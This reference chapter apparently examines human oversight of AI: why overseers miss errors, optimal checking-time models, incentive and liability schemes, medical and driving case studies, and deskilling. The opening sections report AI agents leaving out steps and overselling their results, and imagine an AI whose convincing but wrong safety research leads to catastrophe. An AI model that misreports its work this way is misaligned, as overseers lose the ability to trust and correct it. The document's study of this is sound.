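An overseer who finds an experiment missing from a report often can't tell why. The model may have been unable to run it, or may have been running out of context, the amount of text it can work with at once. Or training may have taught it that leaving out a difficult step is penalized less than trying it and visibly failing. The report is the same in each case. Greenblatt says he isn't sure how much ability or alignment is to blame in many of his own examples.

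Some of what he saw suggests that the models left steps out not only because they were unable to do them. When he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. He also found ways of instructing the models that greatly reduced the problem, and if a model does the missing step when instructed differently, it was able to do it. These instructions did slow the work and cause some other difficulties.

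But a model that can do a task may still fail at it while trying. Each of the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested could solve every family of questions when given four tries, yet all five sometimes failed on a single try. It would be odd to say that a model that miscounts mugs one time in twenty isn't trying to count them. The admission is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a direct question may prompt the model to compare its work with the instructions for the first time.

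Greenblatt suspects that "not trying" reflects a collection of habits that scored well in training, and he doesn't think it is deliberate sabotage. The cause still matters to the overseer because it affects where she should expect errors. A system that is simply unable should make them where the work is hard, while one that has learned to look successful should make them where its graders checked least, and her own checks are probably weak in the same places. A more capable model would help with inability, but it might only get better at looking successful. In either case, asking which parts of the task are unfinished takes very little effort.

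### Plausible but wrong alignment research

Some alignment researchers think that errors of this kind are more likely to cause a catastrophe than deliberate scheming by an AI. They imagine a company that builds an AI good enough to speed up research and asks it how to keep far more powerful systems safe. The AI produces a proposal that looks sound but is wrong. The company can't safely test the proposal by building a more powerful system, because a failure might be irreversible. Asking the AI to criticise or prove its own proposal may not help, since it is easier to find an argument that satisfies a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem. The company concludes that the problem is solved and builds the more powerful system.

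The selection argument implies that the same AI could be reliable where feedback is quick and misleading where it is slow. Developers can try out a supposed improvement in capability, measure the immediate result and discard it if it fails. They have no comparable way to weed out a bad idea about the safety of a system that doesn't exist yet. This answers the objection that an AI whose safety ideas sound good but don't work would have equally bad ideas for making AI more powerful, so the dangerous system would never get built.

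Another objection is that it hardly matters how the AI fails. A company determined to continue will do so whether the AI offers a false solution or admits that it has none, and people can convince themselves, without any help from AI, that they have solved a problem. That may be right about a reckless company. But the difference is large for an overseer who is willing to stop, because she might accept a false solution, while she can't overlook an admission of failure.

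She might also test the AI on problems with checkable answers, but a good record in mathematics would be weak evidence of how far to trust the same system's safety research. Graders in hard-to-check fields have predictable biases, and training rewards work that appeals to those biases. Greenblatt's experience fits this, since overselling was worst on the tasks that were hardest to check. But he eventually found the gaps he describes, sometimes just by asking. For the catastrophe to happen, a whole team would have to miss a decisive error until it was too late to correct.

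## How much checking an overseer has reason to do

An overseer is less likely to find a mistake in a given time when errors are rare or convincing. But she also decides how long to look, and she has less reason to look for long when the system is better. Even an overseer who never tires and knows exactly how often the system fails may find a smaller share of its errors as it improves, because beyond some point further checking isn't worth the effort.

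### The best checking time

Lijo models this decision with search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. A system produces a draft that contains an error with probability q, and the overseer checks it for V minutes. If the draft has an error, her chance of finding it is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time she takes to find an error when there is one. If κ is five minutes, she catches 63% of errors in five minutes of checking, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. She catches fewer errors in each further minute because fewer are left.

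An error that she finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes to deal with later, and c is larger than R. (This c is a cost in minutes, not the decision criterion from signal detection theory.) The expected cost of a draft, in minutes, is

V + q × s(V) × R + q × [1 − s(V)] × c

She should keep checking as long as another minute saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, a share q × exp(−V/κ) of drafts still contain an error that she hasn't found. Another minute finds about 1/κ of those errors, and each find saves c − R minutes. So checking stops paying for itself once the share of drafts with an unfound error falls to

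q† = κ/(c − R)

This is the checking threshold. If the system's error rate is already below q†, she should not check at all. If it is above q†, she should check until the unfound errors have fallen to q†, which takes

V* = κ × ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10, and an escaped error costs 600, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. For an overseer who follows the rule, the formulas give:

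| Error rate, q | Best checking time | Catch rate, s | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 | 3.0 minutes |

As the system's error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the overseer's catch rate drops from 97% to 15%. The same number of errors escape in each of those rows, because she always stops checking when the unfound errors fall to the same level. Her catch rate alone therefore doesn't show whether she is doing her job. A better system saves her time, but the finished work has fewer errors only once the system's error rate is below that level, when she no longer checks at all.

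In this model, an overseer catches a smaller share of a better system's errors, but the number that get through does not rise. The falling catch rate isn't a problem, because she and whoever deals with the errors that get through together spend less time per draft in each successive row of the table.

The model also fits the earlier example of customer letters, in which an overseer caught 40% of errors by reading each letter for five minutes. That catch rate implies a κ of about 9.8 minutes. If missing a wrong price loses 300 minutes and correcting one takes 10, the threshold is about 3.4%. The system was wrong only 3% of the time, so she was right to consider giving up checking. If someone highlighted the prices and κ fell by half, the threshold would drop to 1.7%, and she should then read each letter for nearly three minutes. About 17 errors per thousand letters would escape instead of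 30. Above the threshold, making errors quicker to find is one of the few ways to reduce the number that escape. Raising the stakes also reduces it, because longer checks become worthwhile.

### Trusting the system too much

The overseer can follow this rule only if she knows q. Suppose she over-trusts the system by a factor m, so that she believes the error rate is q/m. She then stops κ × ln(m) minutes too early, and m times as many errors escape. The extra escaped errors are a share (m − 1) × q† of drafts, and each costs c − R minutes more than it would have if she had found it. Since q† × (c − R) equals κ, they cost κ(m − 1) minutes per draft. After subtracting the checking time she saved, the net loss is

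κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ at 5 minutes, an overseer who over-trusts the system by a factor of two loses 1.5 minutes per draft. If she over-trusts it by a factor of ten, she loses 33.5 minutes, even though she hands over the work about 12 minutes sooner. She loses only 7 minutes if she under-trusts it by a factor of ten, so an overseer who isn't sure of the error rate should err towards trusting the system too little.

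The formula applies only if she still does some checking. If over-trust leads her to skip it altogether, the loss is smaller, because there was less checking worth doing. The loss from skipping it is 6.4 minutes per draft for a system with a 3% error rate, and about four seconds at 1%. So, contrary to what people usually fear, over-trust by a given factor does the most damage with systems that are wrong fairly often.

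The fear makes more sense if over-trust grows as the system improves. An overseer might correctly believe that a system is wrong 10% of the time, then stop checking because she is so impressed by an update that cuts this to 5%. The errors she misses would rise from 8.5 to 50 per thousand drafts, and the total time lost per draft would rise from 18 minutes to 30. To make that mistake, she has to believe that the new system errs about a sixth as often as it does.

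Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker has limited time and can either put more effort into each project or take on more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases what the two achieve together. If she overrates it, a better AI can, over some range, make them achieve less because she reduces her own effort too fast. Underrating it only slows the gains.

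### What the results depend on

Lijo's model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs work, and that the overseer never flags something correct. It also assumes that she decides in advance how long to check and keeps reading after she finds an error. If she stops at the first error instead, she misses slightly more errors as the system improves, from 6.0 per thousand at an error rate of 30% to 7.7 at 10% and 8.4 at 2%. This happens because she soon finds an error in a bad draft and stops, but keeps looking through a good one.

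The exponential formula for s matters more. It describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where to look, and who never finishes. Real checks often do finish, as when a person has compared all nine figures in a brief with their sources. When Lijo tried other formulas, the best checking time no longer rose with the logarithm of q, and the share of errors that escaped varied as the system changed. Under any formula, though, someone who believes errors are rarer will not check for longer, so over-trust can't lead her to let fewer errors through.

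This analysis also assumes that κ stays the same as the system improves. If developers mostly remove the errors that are easy to spot, the remaining ones take longer to find. Suppose that a system's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, but κ rises from 5 minutes to 10. The threshold then doubles to 1.7%, and escaped errors double from 8.5 to 17 per thousand, even though the overseer knows the error rate and checks for exactly the right length of time. The improved system is still worth using, because the sum of checking time and expected loss from escaped errors falls from 18 minutes to 16, but this saving doesn't help the customers who receive those errors.

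### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested part of this model. Each draft was a short brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and some drafts contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking the whole brief took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so checking everything was better than checking nothing if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

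When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the amount of checking rose abruptly with that rate. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, the reviewer checked every line in 54% of them, and at 10% and above, in all of them. The reviewer almost never checked only part of a draft, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. The 2% condition contained no wrong drafts and the 5% condition only one, so the test can't show how many errors the reviewer misses when errors are rare.

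Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts of which 30% were wrong, but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. None contained a wrong figure when the reviewer had the true rate. Based on the time values in its instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135. In a further 40 reviews, Lijo added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

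If the 3% error rate had been true, checking nothing would have taken less time overall than checking everything, since the expected loss from errors was 18 minutes. The reviewer therefore reasoned sensibly from a false number. This makes the experiment a good test of whether a false error rate can disable a review that otherwise works, and companies do use AI models to review other models' work. But it is weak evidence about people, since hardly any human reviewer knows to the minute how much time an error would waste, and a person may read a draft out of conscience or skip it out of boredom.

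### When someone else pays for the errors

So far, the overseer has been treated as bearing the full loss from an escaped error, but a customer, a colleague or her employer usually bears most of it. Suppose that an error takes up 600 minutes of the firm's time but only 60 of hers, in apologies and awkward meetings. Her own threshold for checking is then an error rate of 5/50, or 10%. She has no selfish reason to check a system that is wrong 3% of the time, and if she doesn't, 30 errors per thousand escape instead of 8.5.

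The time she spends checking depends on q multiplied by c − R, so having a twelfth as much at stake has the same effect as believing that errors are a twelfth as common. An overseer who doesn't care therefore looks, from outside, just like one who trusts the system too much. Lijo makes this point about the consultants in the jagged-frontier experiment, who worked faster with GPT-4 on the problem it handled badly and got it wrong more often. They may have trusted it too much or had little to lose, and it's impossible to tell which from the published data.

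Employers may unintentionally encourage workers to skip checks, because checking often takes up most of the time that remains once an AI does the work. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft. Lijo points out that if an expert spent that long reviewing every draft, even an AI that wrote drafts instantly could make her only 3.7 times as fast. A manager who wants a larger speedup and measures only time will reward the workers who review least.

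Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides both whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. She and her institution lose different amounts if the task fails. A tiny difference in how well she spots errors can switch her best choice from doing the task herself to delegating it without checking. Access to the AI makes workers who are good at checking more valuable to the institution, but it makes some who are bad at checking less valuable, even though they act rationally and judge the AI's quality correctly. Improving the AI can lower some workers' value further, because it gives them more reason to delegate.

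### Paying for accuracy

An employer can try to solve the problem by paying for good results. Suppose she can't see how carefully the overseer reads, but eventually learns which drafts were wrong. The overseer can skip the check, or spend six minutes on it and catch 70% of errors. If the system is wrong 3% of the time, the check saves about 12 minutes per draft, so it is worth doing.

But the check raises the chance that a draft is correct by only 0.7 × 3%, or 2.1 percentage points. If the overseer earns a bonus for each correct draft, six minutes of checking is worth her time only if the bonus is at least 6/0.021 minutes' pay, or almost five hours' pay. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to exceed 14 hours' pay. She would earn nearly all of this money for drafts that the system got right without her, and no employer would pay that much for a check that saves 12 minutes.

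Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Wharton, they argue that a firm may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The economist Susan Athey reached a related result earlier. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes her model, in which improving an AI can hurt a firm if people then make less effort. The firm can also do better by leaving the final decision to people, even when the AI would decide better, because having the decision motivates them to pay attention.

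Firms do better if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. If the system gets 3% of drafts wrong, and all the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the drafts, then 30% of the drafts in that tenth are wrong. The employer can ask for checks only there, and the bonus for each correct draft falls from almost five hours' pay to about half an hour's. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that knowing when to leave a task to the AI and when to step in is a powerful skill. The uneven abilities of current systems make that skill hard to learn.

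Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem also arises under payment schemes other than a bonus per correct output. Their p is the error rate, which this reference calls q, and their q(e) is the catch rate, s, of someone who makes effort e. In this reference's notation, an output is correct with probability 1 − q(1 − s). They assume that the employer can't see effort, that payments can't be negative, and that each person chooses the effort that suits her best.

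The first theorem covers pay that rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, for a worker who cares only about her average pay. To keep her effort above some fixed level, the employer has to pay her at least C/q on average, where q is the error rate and C depends on the level of effort. The second theorem covers any rule that depends only on which outputs were correct and never pays less for more correct ones. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with colleagues. For the same kind of worker, the average payment has to be at least C × ln(1/q). When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum payment rises a hundredfold under the first theorem but only threefold under the second. Both minimums grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

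As in the example, extra effort can change accuracy only through the outputs that the system got wrong, so its effect on accuracy is proportional to q. To make up for this, pay has to rise ever more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Adding up these increases gives the logarithm.

The proof of the second theorem requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows q and can rewrite the rule as the system improves has more options. At an error rate of 1%, she could offer a bonus that is paid only if 100 drafts in a row are correct. An overseer who checks them all earns it about 74% of the time, and one who checks none earns it about 37% of the time. A bonus of about 27 hours' pay is enough to make checking worthwhile, and it costs the employer an average of 12 minutes' pay per draft. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus for 1,000 correct drafts in a row costs the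 same per draft.

This scheme would be hard to use, though. The employer has to learn the truth about every draft. The overseer loses the whole bonus about a quarter of the time despite doing all the work, and most people would want extra pay for that risk. As the system improves, she has to wait longer for a larger bonus. Yin and colleagues' own solution is to pay people for catching planted errors, because the employer decides how common those are.

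### Professional duty and liability

If the overseer is liable for errors, the assumption that payments can't be negative no longer holds. Instead of a bonus for each correct draft, the overseer in the earlier example could face a penalty of almost five hours' pay for each error that gets through, which gives her the same reason to check. If she checks, only 0.9% of drafts lead to a penalty, so penalties cost her an average of about 2.6 minutes' pay per draft. An employer who compensates her for that and for the six minutes of work pays less than nine minutes' pay per draft. That amount doesn't grow as the system gets better, because the penalty rises only as fast as errors become rarer.

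But the penalty for a single error becomes enormous, and it falls on people who did check, since the overseer in the example misses 30% of errors even when she does everything her employer wants. Many employees could not pay such penalties, and insurance would weaken the incentive to check. The penalty also has to be larger if people can't trace every error to the person who missed it. If they trace only one in ten, it has to be ten times as large.

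Too much liability is also a problem, because it can make the overseer check too much or refuse to use the system. Suppose an escaped error does 600 minutes of damage but the overseer would lose 6,000. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, she will check each draft for about nine minutes, although the best amount of checking is none. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and its user. In the paper's model, the manufacturer chooses how accurate to make the AI, while the user chooses how much effort to make and may overestimate the AI's accuracy. In Lijo's model, raising the user's stakes could in principle offset her over-trust, since she acts on her stakes multiplied by the error rate she expects, but a court would have to know how much she over-trusts.

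A professional duty, if people take it seriously, works differently from payment. A doctor who thinks it is wrong to sign a report she hasn't read has a reason to read every one, whether or not it contains an error. That reason doesn't weaken as errors become rarer, so the payment theorems don't apply to it. Wharton nevertheless warns that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. This may be true, but it is a psychological claim that the economic models don't establish. It seems hard to deny a weaker claim, that a duty to read a report ensures that the doctor opens it but does much less to make her search it for errors.

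Regulators mostly rely on duties of this kind. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what an AI produces before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that a regulator can't easily verify whether these staff are really able to override the system. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 and has not proposed a successor. The paper argues that if anything settles whether human oversight is real before the high-risk duties apply in late 2027, it will be contracts between firms.

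### Do people know the error rate?

All these calculations assume that the overseer knows q, or is wrong about it by a known factor. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people. Most knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many said that they check its output. But people can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing whether q is closer to 1% or 10%, and the best amount of checking is quite different at those two rates.

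Overseers may not learn from experience either. Qi and Wang describe a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan, published in 2026, in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because they learn the truth about only some cases and don't experiment enough to learn about the rest. Similarly, in Lijo's model, an overseer who wrongly believes that a system's error rate is below the threshold stops checking, and then no longer sees the errors that would change her mind. She may never hear about them if a customer bears the consequences. To establish that the error rate is below a threshold of 0.85%, she would have to audit several hundred drafts and find no errors.

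The errors people notice can mislead them about a system's accuracy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when its errors were on easy tasks than when they were on hard ones. An overseer could therefore be too suspicious of a system that occasionally miscounts coffee mugs and too trusting of one that errs only on difficult points of law, even if both have the same error rate.

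People also find it hard to judge whether to trust a system in a particular case. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians had to decide, case by case, whether to trust an AI's list of diagnoses. They decided correctly 61.5% of the time. They made the right diagnosis in 54.5% of those cases, and in 20.8% of the cases where they had misjudged the AI. Some cases probably made both judgments harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much judging the AI correctly would have improved their diagnoses.

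People can also trust AI too little. Alex Moehring and his collaborators studied hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. According to Wharton's account, radiologists who had the AI did no better on average than those who didn't, because they gave its predictions too little weight. They also treated its predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based largely on the same information.

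### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues lowered an AI's reliability during an experiment without telling the people who relied on it (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper counts final-year medical students, who were 37.5% of the group, as physicians. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, it classified nine of the first ten recordings correctly, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

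The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, accepting every recommendation would have given them 90%. In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording and there were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy meant that the physicians caught 58% of the AI's errors. A pilot study had shown that these recordings were about as difficult as the earlier ones.

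Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. The researchers expected this to protect them. These physicians' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. But after they saw the AI's recommendations, only 52% of their final answers in the last block were right, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Answering first didn't help in this experiment, but with 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the gap could be chance, so it is too weak to show that answering first does harm.

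Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, while its reliability fell from 90% to zero. In the group that answered first, physicians also became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

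Like Lijo's AI reviewer, the physicians had received a false figure for the system's reliability. The reviewer let errors through because it didn't check, but the physicians listened to every recording. Those who answered first had often reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Lijo's model can't represent this, because its overseer always corrects the errors she finds. Paying her to check for longer would not help if she then chose the machine's answer over her own.

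The experiment compressed a decline that might take months in a hospital into 40 recordings, and it always presented the blocks in the same order. The physicians had no patient to examine and never learned which answers were right. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, the researchers can't tell how much of that block's result came from the mismatch and how much from the AI's errors. A physician with ten cases and no feedback also has very little evidence for estimating q. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a failing system, because they can monitor its results across many patients.

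## How overseers lose the skill and readiness to step in

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment often had the right answer and gave it up, but other overseers never reach it or reach it too late. To step in, an overseer needs the skill to do the task or at least judge it, knowledge of what is happening at that moment, and enough time to act. A veteran programmer who comes back from lunch to find that a coding agent has rewritten forty files has the skill but doesn't know what the agent did. If the new code is already running on customers' machines, she has also run out of time.

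### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts with an engineer who thinks the operators of an industrial plant are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the engineer couldn't automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. This skill fades without use, and after years of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy adjustment. His knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge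 mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had learned by running them manually, which later operators would never do.

The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm can't do that, so he decides with very little information. Alarms also tend to go off in unusual conditions, when he needs more skill than normal but has less.

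Asking the operator only to watch, and to call an expert if something looks wrong, doesn't avoid these problems, because the expert needs practice too. And according to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

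Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators. She suggests that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

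Her paper is an argument built on earlier studies of operators, and it doesn't measure how fast skill fades or whether it fades faster when the machine is better. The argument applies unevenly to current AI. A chemical plant tends to need its operator in unusual conditions, but a language model may also fail at simple tasks, such as counting coffee mugs, that people can correct without years of practice. Lost skill therefore matters most for errors that only an expert would recognise.

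### Experienced doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are usually assessed by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

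The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A drop of this size would matter a great deal to an overseer. If a system is wrong 3% of the time and her catch rate falls by a fifth, from 70% to 56%, the errors she misses rise from 9 per thousand outputs to about 13. The comparison with oversight is fairly close here, because a doctor has to find for herself any growth the AI misses.

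But the AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remain even after the adjustments. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as you would expect if their early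 results had been partly luck.

The results with AI add to these doubts. On days when the system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days when it was off but less than the 28.4% before the system arrived. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Something, such as a change in the patients or the workload, may therefore have lowered detection after the system arrived, whether or not it was on. The doctors may also have become less careful on both kinds of day, or the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% may be due to chance.

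Even if the AI did cause the drop, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors did nearly as many colonoscopies without AI in the second period as in the first. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect a change in behaviour, in which doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI than without it. The distinction matters because a doctor can presumably drop a bad habit faster than relearn a skill.

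A later study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
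|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything between a small rise and a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had, on average, 17 more months of colonoscopy experience in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The study also excluded growths under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, so any decline in their detection was probably in less serious growths.

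The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that might lose its AI for a month, but not one that keeps it running and relies on doctors to catch what it misses. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. One study is not enough to establish that using AI makes experienced doctors worse at their jobs.

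### Drivers who have to take over

Supervised driver assistance shows how an overseer can keep the skill to step in but lose the readiness. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. After a month of supervising the car, she still knows how to drive, but she may be unaware of what is on the road ahead.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. The driver supervising the car had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive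 driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

Ordinary drivers also look away. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for about a month. The car reminded them to pay attention when it detected too little steering. They learned to respond to the reminders faster but also became more likely to look away or take both hands off the wheel just before and after one. In effect, they learned to satisfy the reminders while paying less attention than safe driving requires.

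The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Autopilot in the same year. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough data, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds. Many of these drivers therefore had time to act and didn't use it. Because the regulator looked only at crashes, we can't infer from these figures how often drivers using Autopilot are inattentive.

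How long a driver needs to take back control from an automated car depends on the situation. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. People react faster when they can see that they have to, though even then a few seconds can be too long.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a lorry has stopped in its lane 120 metres ahead. The car doesn't react, so the driver has to brake. Hard braking takes 7.5 metres per second off the car's speed every second, so it needs 30²/(2 × 7.5), or 60 metres, to stop. Before that, it covers 30 metres for each second she takes to look up, understand what she sees and press the pedal.

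| Time until she brakes | Distance covered by then | Total distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 90 m | Stops 30 m before the lorry |
| 2 seconds | 60 m | 120 m | Only just stops in time |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 150 m | Hits the lorry at 76 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 180 m | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h |

Braking is also the simplest thing she might have to do. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. At 30 metres per second, the car would cover more than a kilometre in that time.

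Most overseers of AI have more time than this. They can hold a report until someone has read it, and the owner of a coding agent can usually pause it. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and sees the real difficulty in processes that can't stop, such as an aircraft in flight. An overseer who has paused an agent still has to work out what it has done, which may mean reading thousands of words of messages, but nothing gets worse while she reads. Pausing is too late if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a database, which is one reason agents ask for approval before such steps.

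### Does an overseer need to be able to do the task?

Perhaps it doesn't matter much if overseers lose the ability to do the task. Managers supervise engineers whose work they couldn't do, and an editor can tell that a novel drags without being able to write a better one.

For many tasks, checking can require a different skill from doing, as when someone who can't program sees at once that a list is out of order. An editor practises reading, the skill she needs, every time she edits. Managers and editors also rarely have to finish the work themselves, because they can send it back or give it to someone else. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between handover, in which a person takes over from a failing system, and error detection, in which she spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Handover requires her to do the task as well as recognise the error.

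The objection fails when the overseer has to take over immediately and nobody else can, as in a car. It also fails when recognising the error is most of the task. For example, a doctor who can no longer spot adenomas can't check whether an AI has missed one.

Omissions are harder to catch than visible errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when she would lose her feel for a strategic omission. She can probably still recognise a badly worded clause. To notice a missing clause, she has to think of what she would have included herself, which is closer to drafting. This is a thought experiment, but it fits the complaint that AI agents' reports leave out the steps they skipped. A good employee, by contrast, tells her manager when she is out of her depth, so the manager's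 lack of expertise matters less.

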